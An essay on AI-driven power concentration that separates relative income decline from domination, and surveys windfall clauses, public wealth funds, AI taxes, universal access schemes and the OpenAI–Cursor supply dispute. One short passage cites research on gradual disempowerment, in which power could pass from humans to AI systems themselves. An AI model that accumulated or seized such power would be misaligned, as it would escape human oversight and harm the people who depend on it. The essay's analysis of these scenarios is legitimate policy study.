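# Remedies for Inequality and Remedies for Domination When AI Shifts Power

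## Relative decline and domination as two separate problems

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may leave most people with a smaller share of the world's income and influence. It may also put them under the power of whoever directs the most capable systems. A society can have either problem without the other, and a measure that solves one can leave the other unchanged. In public debate, people often group both problems under a name such as "power concentration" and propose one mixed list of measures for them, including cash payments, public investment funds, antitrust suits, and constitutional limits.

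Relative decline is a fall in a group's share of income or influence, whether or not its absolute position worsens. A family whose income rises by a fifth while everyone else's doubles has declined in this sense. Domination is being subject to another party's power to interfere in one's life at will, without an effective check, even if that party never uses the power.

The idea of domination comes from republican political philosophy, a tradition that goes back to Rome. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the tradition to AI, quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's 1996 definition. One person dominates another to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. A burglar has the capacity to interfere but lacks impunity where the police do their job. A judge can take away someone's house without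 fear of punishment, but not at will, because statutes and appeals constrain the decision. The phrase "to the extent that" makes domination a matter of degree, so even a weak check can reduce it.

The claim that a party can dominate without doing anything is contested. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, contrasts Pettit's view with Isaiah Berlin's "negative liberty", which holds that people are free to the degree that nobody interferes with their activity. A slave whose master is too lazy to interfere is largely free on Berlin's view but unfree on Pettit's, because the master could start interfering at any time. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", under which people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without the fear or deference that a power to interfere might inspire.

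According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, theorists tend to agree that domination is an unconstrained and unjust kind of power, but only some hold that having such power is enough, even if it is never used. A defender of Berlin's view can reply to them that a power nobody is likely to use does its subjects little harm. Anyone who accepts that reply will see nothing wrong with a benevolent company that controls everything, as long as it stays benevolent.

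### Income rights, control rights and two families of remedy

Ownership combines two kinds of rights that the law can separate. Income rights entitle the holder to the returns from an asset, such as dividends. Control rights let the holder decide how others may use it, through votes, vetoes or the power to shut a system down. A non-voting share provides income without control, while a salaried chief executive may have a great deal of control and own no shares. AI could separate the two further. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "A-corp", a legal entity that humans would own and AI systems would run. They aim to settle who is responsible for harm an AI causes, but their design would also let a person own a company whose AI manager signs its contracts.

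Remedies divide the same way. Sharing remedies spread the gains from AI without changing who directs it. They include payments, subsidies, access to AI services, and public wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds whose returns go to citizens or public spending. Control remedies change or limit who directs AI. They include breaking up companies, vetoes, having many separate parties hold capable systems, and structural separation, which bars a company from owning two linked businesses, such as a cloud service and an AI developer that rents from it. Some measures do both. For example, a voting share gives its holder income and a small amount of control that depends on who else votes.

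### Obedient systems with few operators

Much AI safety research aims at alignment, in the sense of making a system do what its designers intend. Alignment would solve neither relative decline nor domination, because someone would still choose what the system should do, and few organisations can build and run the most capable systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that harmful human use may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. They also consider a permanent loss of human influence possible amid material prosperity.

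Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people. Firms needed workers, whose wages paid for most of what the firms sold. Governments needed taxpayers, as well as soldiers and clerks who could refuse an order. If AI takes over these roles, institutions no longer need people and can drift away from what people want, even if every AI system follows its instructions. In the milder version of their scenario, "relative disempowerment", people lose economic influence even though they keep or increase their wealth.

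Kulveit and colleagues distinguish power that gathers in a small group of humans from power that passes to the AI systems themselves. The second possibility is more speculative, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in both their account and another gradual account. However that dispute is resolved, the choice between sharing and control remedies arises as soon as a few humans direct systems that everyone else relies on.

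### Three test cases

Three imaginary cases keep the problems apart.

- **The rich neighbour** bought shares in AI companies early and now earns a thousand times as much as anyone else on the street. She cannot get anybody dismissed, cut off their electricity or have a law changed.
- **The generous controller** directs the AI systems that run a country's businesses and public services, and pays every resident more than they ever earned from work. No contract, court or election obliges him to continue. He can stop at will.
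- **The controller who pays nothing** holds the same power and keeps the proceeds.

The street with the rich neighbour is an example of relative decline without domination. Her wealth creates a benign inequality, a gap that gives the better-off no unchecked power over the rest. "Benign" refers only to power, so the gap may still be unfair, and the other residents may mind it very much if she outbids them for houses.

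The generous controller can keep everyone out of poverty and, if his payments are large enough, keep anyone's share of income from falling. He still dominates every resident. Even a resident with plenty of money who wants to criticise him in public has a reason to hesitate, and would fail Pettit's eyeball test.

Residents under the controller who pays nothing have both problems, but the domination is easy to miss because, unlike poverty, the lack of a check on his power is not visible. If a campaign forces him to pay them, their poverty ends, but his power remains unchecked, like the generous controller's. If a campaign only strips him of his power, they no longer have a master, but they may have no income if no employer needs their labour. They therefore need remedies for both inequality and domination.

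People can mistake either problem for the other, treating the rich neighbour as if she controlled them or the generous controller as if he were merely rich.

### A worked example: income doubles, share halves

In a hypothetical country of 100 households, each household has an income of 10 units a year. Eighty households live on wages, and the other twenty own the companies that will build AI. The wage households together earn 800 of the country's 1,000 units, or 80 per cent.

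AI then raises the country's income to 4,000. The wage households now earn 1,600 between them, 20 each. Their income has doubled and their share has halved, to 40 per cent. The owners take the remaining 2,400, which is 120 each, six times what a wage household gets. (The fourfold growth follows from the set-up. A group's share is its income *y* divided by the total *Y*. If *y* doubles while *y*/*Y* halves, *Y* must quadruple.)

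Whether the wage households have done well depends on which figure one uses, the doubling or the halving. Both are correct, but neither measures who has power over whom.

Two different countries fit these accounts. In one, the twenty owners hold stakes in a dozen competing AI companies, customers can change supplier within a week, and courts enforce contracts against rich and poor alike. In the other, one of the twenty directs the only system that handles payroll, hospital admissions and policing, and no court, legislature or rival can overrule her. Even a complete set of household tax returns would not distinguish the two countries. If the 4,000 were divided evenly, with 40 going to each household, the director in the second country would still decide whether anyone gets paid next month.

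An observer could tell the two countries apart only by asking about control rights: who can dismiss the director, who can stop a payment, how quickly a household can switch to another provider, and whether anyone has ever won a case against the people in charge. National accounts don't record this information. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that strong growth and apparent prosperity could mask an underlying shift in economic power.

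### Walzer on monopoly and dominance

The American political theorist Michael Walzer drew a related distinction in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Societies distribute many kinds of goods, such as money, political office, medical care, education and honour. Walzer calls a good dominant if having it lets people command a wide range of other goods. He calls a good monopolised if one person or group successfully holds it against all rivals. Dominance and monopoly raise different objections, which lead to different remedies.

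Someone who objects to the monopoly wants the good spread around until there is what Walzer calls simple equality, where if one person has fourteen hats, so does the other. Someone who objects to the dominance can accept very unequal holdings of hats or money, as long as they cannot also buy court judgments and seats in parliament, so the remedy is to block those exchanges. Walzer favours this second remedy. The blog post *spheres of justice 3* (2019) quotes him recommending "the reduction of dominance – not, or not primarily," the breakup of monopoly. Knoll reports that Walzer thought a regime of equal shares would not last long and would require continual state intervention.

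Walzer illustrates the alternative, "complex equality", with political office. If citizen X wins an election against citizen Y, the two are unequal in politics. They remain equals in general so long as the office doesn't bring X better medical care, better schools for his children or business opportunities. The rich neighbour fits this pattern, having a great deal of one good but being unable to use it to gain command over people.

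Walzer's distinction between monopoly and dominance matches the two families of remedy closely but not exactly. Payments address monopoly because they spread money, the dominant good. Blocked exchanges limit what wealth can buy, so they resemble control remedies. An antitrust breakup fits less well because it attacks a monopoly but is also a control remedy, since it changes who directs the AI. If a breakup produces five companies that can each still buy legislators, dominance in Walzer's sense remains. AI capability may also be an unusually convertible good, since one system can draft contracts, watch a crowd and write campaign messages. That would make exchanges harder to block than in Walzer's examples.

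Knoll finds a gap in Walzer's theory. Walzer relies on political power to guard the boundaries between goods but does not explain what stops officials from crossing those boundaries themselves. Even with every good in its proper place, officials could still interfere arbitrarily with citizens. Knoll suggests reading Walzer together with Pettit, who relies on a division of powers and on citizens who contest what their government does. Anyone who wants a state to restrain AI companies faces the same problem, since the state could also use its power arbitrarily.

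### One risk category for both problems

People who catalogue AI risks have mostly not separated relative decline from domination. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 risks, in which 272 experts were surveyed in repeated anonymous rounds and could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The risk categories come from an existing taxonomy, which condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. One category is called "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Its description begins with power and resources gathering in certain groups and ends with inequitable distribution and greater inequality, so power appears as the cause and inequality as the harm. That description would barely cover a controller who centralised all the power but shared the benefits generously. The next category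 is about inequality and job quality, but it includes "exploitative dependencies" between workers and employers, which sounds much like domination.

The merged category ranked among the five most severe. The experts who rated it gave, on average, an 18 per cent chance (95 per cent interval 12 to 25) of catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual, and an 11 per cent chance if governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures are averages of personal belief, not calibrated forecasts. The figures are also hard to use for choosing a remedy because they kept the description of the pragmatic efforts deliberately brief, so readers cannot tell whether the seven-point reduction comes from taxes and transfers, limits on control, or neither.

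The experts' written reasons show how broad the category is. One points to the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 stock index, which that expert puts at 38 per cent. Another imagines three AI corporations selling their data to a government, which then uses it for surveillance. A third expects established firms to use their control of computing power to squeeze out new laboratories, and measures the damage by investors' losses. The first example concerns market value, while the second is a familiar kind of domination. Saeri and colleagues concede that their groupings may have masked important distinctions within categories.

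Advocacy groups also present remedies for the two problems together. The Future of Life Institute's project page, *AI’s Role in Reshaping Power Distribution*, lists the Windfall Trust, a plan for a global safety net against joblessness from AI, beside a programme of up to $4 million in grants against AI-driven power concentration. Both may be worth funding, but the safety net, however generous, would not by itself reduce anyone's control over others.

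### Whether inequality always becomes domination

Anyone who has watched money influence politics may find the distinction naive. On this view, the rich neighbour funds a candidate, then buys a newspaper, and within ten years her neighbours do what she wants. Walzer's work supports this suspicion. He names money as the main dominant good of contemporary societies and holds that its convertibility allows the rich to dominate the poor. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades turning economic power into influence over policy and culture, and they expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to shape the rules that let them grow wealthier still.

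The objection that large fortunes always lead to domination is too strong, because whether they do depends on what a society lets money buy. Even if the objection were right, how quickly and by what route wealth turns into domination would still determine which remedy comes first.

The tobacco companies took decades to turn their wealth into power, working through legislators and advertising. When the conversion is that slow, payments can go out first, while courts and elections still work well enough to tax the fortunes and restrict what they can buy. The director of the only payroll system can dominate people within an afternoon and without a fortune, because her power comes from running the system. In her case a control remedy has to come first, because if she keeps her position, she can refuse both the payments and any remedy meant to follow them.

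The objection implies that, if wealth at the top is what buys power, sharing remedies reduce domination only to the extent that they shrink that wealth relative to everyone else's. In the worked example, the wage households' income doubled, but the owners went from having the same income as them to having six times as much.

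## Windfall clauses, profit-sharing pledges and public wealth funds

In the worked example, the gap between the owners and the wage households grew because most of the gains from AI came as profit. Sharing remedies give everyone else a claim on that profit. A company can promise a share of the profit before earning it, a state-owned fund can own shares in the company, or a government can tax the profit. The design determines how much money reaches people, when they get it, and who chooses the recipients.

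### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract that would commit AI companies to donating part of their profits if those profits became enormous. Companies would sign before anyone knows which developer will succeed. Signing then costs a company little, because it will probably never have to pay, and it can immediately earn goodwill from employees, customers and governments.

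A windfall clause takes effect when a company's profits reach a set share of gross world product, the world's yearly economic output. A fixed dollar threshold would shrink relative to world output if AI made the economy grow much faster. O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits of about 1 per cent of world output, before income tax, as a windfall, and they found no company in history that had earned that much. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06 per cent.

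The obligation works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. The table uses the illustrative rates from *The Windfall Clause* for a company whose profit is 2 per cent of world output. If world output is $120 trillion a year, close to its present level, that profit is $2.4 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the bracket | Payment |
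|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $250.8 billion, a little over 10 per cent of its profit. Divided equally among the world's eight billion people, that is about $30 each. A company that earned 10 per cent of world output would owe about 18 per cent of its profit.

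The 1 per cent bracket would raise little money, but it has a legal purpose. A company that has already made small payments will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The payments would also give the recipient some practice in handling the money before the sums become large.

That recipient is the "distributor", an organisation that is the other party to the contract and passes the money on. O'Keefe and colleagues leave its design open but suggest elected decision-makers, published reasons for major decisions, and a right for individuals to challenge its management in court. They want it to work globally, because a national tax would mostly benefit the country where the successful company is based.

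The directors of an American company must act in its interests, so a shareholder might sue to stop them giving away $250 billion. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts usually defer to directors' business judgment but expect donations to be reasonable. To judge what is reasonable, the courts use the tax deduction for corporate gifts as a guide, and a windfall payment could exceed its cap of 10 per cent of taxable income.

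O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They imagine a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, which would then owe $488 billion a year. They discount future payments at 10 per cent a year and allow for the 99 per cent chance that the company never pays, which brings the expected cost to about $650 million. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave $414 million in the same 2010 dollars.

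This argument weakens as a company's prospects improve. If a company expects a windfall, signing has a high expected cost, so its directors have less reason to sign and a weaker defence if shareholders sue. O'Keefe and colleagues called their project time-sensitive because they expected companies to lose interest as the prospect of a windfall became clearer.

### The clause in a development race

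Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* whether such a pledge could also make AI development safer. They extended a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several firms race to build a transformative system. Each firm has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

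"Enmity", *e*, measures the firms' rivalry by how bad a firm considers losing to a rival, compared with disaster. At *e* = 0.5, losing is half as bad as disaster. When the firms know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

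The clause adds two quantities, the share *τ* of the prize that the winner must donate and a number *d* that measures how bad the firms consider those donations compared with disaster. The winner and losers value the donated part equally, so the gap between winning and losing narrows. Enmity falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

If the winner in the example has to donate half the prize, and *d* is 0.3, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. The leader's safety level rises to 0.68, which cuts the chance of disaster to 32 per cent. Despite the donation, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58, because the prize is more likely to survive.

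Bova and colleagues found that firms would gain from joining under a wide range of conditions. In their central case, two firms sign before either knows who is ahead, and both benefit from pledging the entire prize as long as they consider the donations no more than about 40 per cent as bad as disaster. Joining is more attractive when there are more competitors or their capabilities are closer, because both conditions make the race more dangerous. A leader that would have been fully safe anyway gains nothing from joining and gives up part of its prize.

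But the strong results require very large pledges. Eliminating the risk in the example above would take a pledge of about 68 per cent of the prize. The illustrative brackets take about 10 per cent from a company earning 2 per cent of world output, and a 10 per cent pledge raises the leader's safety level only from 0.40 to 0.43.

The model has other limits. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which protects signatories from being undercut by a firm outside the agreement but also lets any one firm block the clause. The model assumes a single round with a single winner, that the winner pays, and that the prize is something the winner can divide and hand over, such as profits. A donation would do little to reassure a firm that mainly fears a rival's control of the technology, so its enmity would hardly fall.

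### Who directs the donated money

The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the company's managers would in practice choose who receives the donated profits. Without the clause, a founder who owns 10 per cent of a company might have 10 per cent of its profits to spend as he likes. If the company donates half its profits and he picks the recipients, he has 5 per cent for himself and directs another 50 per cent. He couldn't spend the donated money on himself, but he could fund his political causes. The leaders of AI companies would then have more to gain from winning the race and more to fear from a rival's victory, which would make the race more dangerous.

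One half is too high for the illustrative brackets, because 50 per cent is only the top marginal rate. At profits of 2 per cent of world output, the founder would direct about 19 per cent of the profits, including his own share, which is still nearly twice what he had before.

A commenter on the post replied that the original proposal sends the money to a trust outside the company's control. The post's author answered that no company seemed to have set up such a binding trust, and that if one did, managers would have a large say in the trust's make-up. O'Keefe and colleagues lend this worry some support, because they suggest winning companies' agreement by letting them influence the spending.

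The contract could remove most of this discretion by fixing the recipients in advance, for example as an equal cash payment to every person. The post lists this among its possible repairs. O'Keefe and colleagues oppose a cash-only plan because some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar. But somebody would have to choose which programmes to fund, and the power to choose is valuable when the budget is $250 billion a year.

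### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had a limit on investors' profits that resembled a windfall clause. When the non-profit created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped first-round investors' returns at one hundred times what they put in, with any excess going to the non-profit. An investor who contributed $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. Investors received ordinary shares, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent.

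The Foundation may do better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is only moderately successful, because its stake gains value well before any investor would have reached the cap. In the extreme case the cap was meant for, the Foundation gives up its claim to everything above the cap. OpenAI could make this change because the pledge was part of its own corporate structure, which it could renegotiate with investors and regulators. A windfall clause would give an outside distributor a contract to enforce.

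### Public wealth funds in Alaska and in OpenAI's proposals

A public wealth fund that already owns shares doesn't have to wait for a company to keep a pledge to share its profits. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*).

Alaska's fund is the usual model for AI proposals because it pays residents directly. A 1976 constitutional amendment requires at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Residents have a right to a yearly dividend, which a statute sets by a formula based on five years of earnings. Since 2016, however, the state's politicians have departed from the formula and decided the amount in the annual budget. They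 now draw about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year and divide it between dividends and public services. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 a person.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) applies a similar model to AI. The version first released in April proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and in the businesses that adopt their systems, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

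OpenAI's paper does not specify where the fund's first assets would come from. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels points to a separate proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a yearly levy of 2.5 per cent of the market value of companies above a certain size, payable in shares. If a company issued new shares for the levy each year and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22 per cent of the company after ten years.

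A more modest plan emerged in July. Altman had suggested that each leading AI company contribute a 5 per cent stake, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Financial Express' *Why does OpenAI want the US government to own a 5% stake* reported that the talks were at an early stage and that it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the offer at between 1 and 5 per cent, in donated shares.

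Economists quoted by Zuckerman warn that the US government, which runs a deficit, would have to borrow to buy shares, whereas Norway and Alaska had oil revenue to invest. Donated shares would avoid this problem. Zuckerman also suspects that a fund may mainly shield AI companies from regulation and competition.

The sums per person are small for now. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5 per cent stake is worth $42.6 billion, the figure given in The News' *OpenAI seeks to hand Trump administration a 5% stake under new proposal*. That is about $125 for each of roughly 340 million US residents. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, roughly as Alaska's does, each resident would get about $6 a year. OpenAI is preparing to list on the stock market, and Zuckerman writes that it could then be valued at more than $1 trillion, though he has doubts. At $1 trillion,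 the stake would be worth $50 billion and the yearly payment about $7.

To pay every US resident $1,000, matching Alaska's dividend, the fund would need assets of $6.8 trillion. With 5 per cent stakes, the contributing companies would have to be worth $136 trillion, more than the world's yearly output. A larger stake would help, such as the 50 per cent in a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. With a smaller stake, the plan is closer to insurance than to an income, because it pays a meaningful amount only if AI companies become vastly more valuable, which is also when people are most likely to need the money. Even paying the $6 might require selling shares, because OpenAI, as Zuckerman notes, appears to have struggled to make a profit.

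### Taxing AI software or taxing machines

Governments can tax AI without the companies' consent, but how much they raise depends on what they tax. The survey *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares a tax on AI software with taxes on computing hardware and robots. The software tax might be a charge per token, the small unit of text in which developers measure language model use. In each case, the government divides the proceeds equally among everyone.

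Their framework treats production as a combination of physical capital, including computers and robots, and instructions, which come from either human minds or AI software. Neither can replace the other, so income tends to flow to whichever is scarce. Once AI can perform every essential task, instructions are no longer scarce, because companies can copy software onto any suitable machine. Companies still have to build the machines, so in the long run the owners of physical capital receive nearly all income, and the shares going to human work and software approach zero.

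A tax on software therefore loses its base. Suppose software earns 20 per cent of national income. A 30 per cent tax on those earnings raises 6 per cent of national income. If software's share later falls to 1 per cent, the same tax raises 0.3 per cent. A 30 per cent tax on hardware and other capital earning 90 per cent of national income would raise 27 per cent.

In the short run, however, Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality, possibly by more than a capital tax would, because fewer people own AI software than own capital in general. They add that the software's owners could reduce their tax bill by manipulating the price of AI services.

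The long-run result in Growiec and colleagues' survey depends on the assumption that each input earns roughly what it contributes to output, and they leave monopoly power unspecified. If a few developers could keep competitors out and charge far above cost, software might keep a large share of income and a token tax would keep its base. The survey also assumes that AI improves faster than human work does, that investment in machines keeps pace with the economy, and that humans keep control of the AI systems. It compares whether each policy raises or lowers inequality but does not estimate by how much. In practice, a charge per token might also fall partly on hardware, since producing tokens takes computing power.

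Owners can avoid hardware taxes by moving capital abroad, so governments would need to coordinate. One alternative in the survey is to sell permits before anyone builds the computers or robots, which makes evasion harder.

Growiec and colleagues single out "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of capital income, as the only policy in their comparison that changes the distribution of ownership. People must not be able to sell their holdings, because a few buyers could otherwise accumulate them and the inequality would return.

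### Control rights after the payments

A capital tax, however high, leaves the computers and robots with the same owners, who still decide what to run on them. Universal basic capital spreads ownership, but the survey defines it by the income people receive and doesn't say who would vote the shares. Under OpenAI's 5 per cent plan, existing shareholders would keep the other 95 per cent of each company. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause distributes profits from AI "but does not distribute control of it". They would make any shares a company paid out non-voting, to avoid legal complications.

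They do discuss a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and give people votes as well as dividends. They expect company boards to resist it with a "poison pill", a defence that dilutes an unwelcome buyer's holding, often once it reaches 10 to 15 per cent. At some companies, including Alphabet, the share structure would prevent a buyer from gaining meaningful control at any price.

Leaving control with the company also puts the payments at risk. A company that owed a windfall payment would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that it might defeat legal challenges or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. Among other safeguards, they suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. To be sure of collecting the money, the distributor would need some of the capability that the clause otherwise leaves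 with the company.

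## Universal access to AI and possession of AI models

Some schemes would give people AI itself instead of a share of its profits. A person with a capable system can use it to earn money, check a contract or contest an official's decision. Wide access might therefore help with both relative decline and domination, but this depends on whether "access" means permission to use a model that runs on its owner's computers, possession of a copy, or the means to train a new model.

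| What people have | Example | Who can end it | What they still need from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use a hosted model | A free chatbot account | The model's owner | The model, the chips and continued consent |
| Possession of a copy | A downloaded model on a hospital's own servers | Nobody can recall the copy | Chips, electricity and newer versions |
| The means to train a model | A public laboratory with a large computing cluster | Whoever controls its budget or its supply of chips | New chips, data and skilled staff |

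### Free accounts, universal basic compute and the "Right to AI"

Most people who use AI have only permission to use a model they don't possess, and many pay nothing. Meta, for example, gives away Muse, a personal AI agent that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. According to The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies*, Muse can negotiate deals, complete purchases and make phone calls for its user.

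A free account reduces relative decline only if the people falling behind use it. The National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* describes adoption as concentrated among higher-income, highly educated and white-collar users. It also cites a Pew Research Center finding that 51 per cent of Americans had avoided AI chatbots, with privacy as a leading reason. If that pattern lasts, offering access to everyone on equal terms could widen the gap.

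Altman suggested a more ambitious version in a 2024 podcast interview. Under "universal basic compute", everyone would receive a slice of a future model's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate. He did not say whether the slice would be a fixed amount or a fixed share, and the two would lead to very different results.

Suppose each person receives enough computing power to produce 10 million tokens a month. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for its model GPT-6.2 Sol, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), so this allotment would be worth $100 a month. If computing power becomes ten times as plentiful and the price therefore falls to $1 per million, a fixed amount of computing power would do as much work as before but be worth only $10 a month, and its holder would have fallen behind everyone who owns the new capacity.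 A fixed share of total computing power would have grown to produce 100 million tokens a month and would still be worth $100.

As with universal basic capital, resale could undo the scheme. Someone who sells the entitlement itself, rather than just one month's tokens, receives no further allotments.

A generous controller of AI, who pays everyone well but can stop at will, could adopt universal basic compute without giving up any power. Everyone's share of compute would run on his machines, so he could read their requests, refuse those that would help them organise against him, and close any account. Universal basic compute is therefore a remedy for inequality rather than domination, even though it gives people something more useful than cash.

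OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 includes a "Right to AI". According to Salvaggio (2026), *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, OpenAI asks policymakers to treat access to AI as they treated access to electricity and the internet, with subsidies if necessary, and mentions schools, libraries and underserved communities. Salvaggio objects that OpenAI then immediately asks governments for faster energy construction and investment credits, which would help it expand.

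The comparison with electricity could support a stronger right than the one Salvaggio describes. Many governments require an electricity company to serve every customer in its area and restrict when it may disconnect them. A right to AI that imposed similar duties would limit what the supplier can do, whereas a subsidy only commits the government to paying the supplier. OpenAI is offering up to $1 million in credits for its own models to people who work on its policy ideas, so a researcher who used them to study dependence on AI companies would depend on OpenAI for that work.

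### OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor

A dispute in 2026 shows how the owner of an AI model can withdraw access to it. Cursor is a coding tool that offers AI models from several developers. On 14 August, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had already absorbed his AI laboratory xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide it with future models, including Astra.

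OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives distrust as the reason for cancelling its contract with Cursor. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The Cursor contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited period after a change of ownership, and OpenAI did so with the longest notice the contract provided.

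OpenAI's power over Cursor was not entirely "at will" in Pettit's sense. OpenAI could cancel because Cursor had changed hands, and it had to give notice. But no outside body had to agree that SpaceX was untrustworthy. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that Cursor's users were in a weaker position, with about 75 days' notice under a contract they had never seen. European rules let cloud customers switch provider on two months' notice, but they don't protect customers whose provider ends the service. Nobody has yet ruled on whether these rules cover AI models.

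The practical harm would have been small. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that he had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", but put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5 per cent. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, which quotes him, also reports that users could still have used OpenAI's models with their own accounts or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure.

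OpenAI never cut off access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the company extended the deadline in November and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, now called Grok Build, also received the Astra models, and OpenAI obtained stronger protections on how customers use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

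SpaceX had bargaining power because it owned a frontier laboratory and the product already used other suppliers. A small company built around a single model would have had far less, and residents under the generous controller would have no other supplier.

One possible check is a duty to serve. *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes a neutrality requirement for AI developers that supply other companies, similar to the "net neutrality" rules for broadband providers. It argues that a developer that also sells its own applications has a conflict of interest. The rule would reduce domination by limiting the supplier's discretion. It might not have settled the Cursor dispute, though, because OpenAI complained of broken contracts, and any workable rule would let a supplier drop a customer who breaks their contract. A court or regulator would have to decide whether the complaint was true.

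Customers can also lose hosted access without any dispute with the provider. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 for software developers on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. Versions that customers have adapted to their own work will stop working the same day. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much per input token, although a cheaper model is available.

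### Personal agents and the cost of leaving

Cursor's users could change models with little trouble. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, expects personal agents to be different. Its November 2026 report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, warns that these agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies.

Von Thun, who co-wrote the report, accepts in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that people can switch between language models fairly easily, but argues that agents are harder to leave. An agent builds up a detailed picture of its user's preferences and connects to their bank, calendar, email and social media, and a user who switches must rebuild all of that. He adds that Google, Meta and Microsoft are bundling agents with products people already use, while restricting rivals' access to those products.

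The institute has stronger evidence of bundling than of lock-in. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, presents the report with a chart showing which of 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products steer users towards the company's own services and which share data with its assistant. This count indicates how easily a company can put its agent in front of people. Measuring lock-in would require data on how many users had tried to switch, how long it took and what they lost. The major companies only began releasing consumer agents in mid-2026, so there has been little time to collect this data.

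Other work supports this mechanism but does not measure it. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) describe a "context flywheel", in which each conversation or uploaded file improves an assistant's results, which attracts more use and yields more data. If the data stays inside one platform, users lose more by leaving. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* describes a similar problem for programmers, who can give a rival model a written summary of the work so far but not the first model's accumulated internal reasoning.

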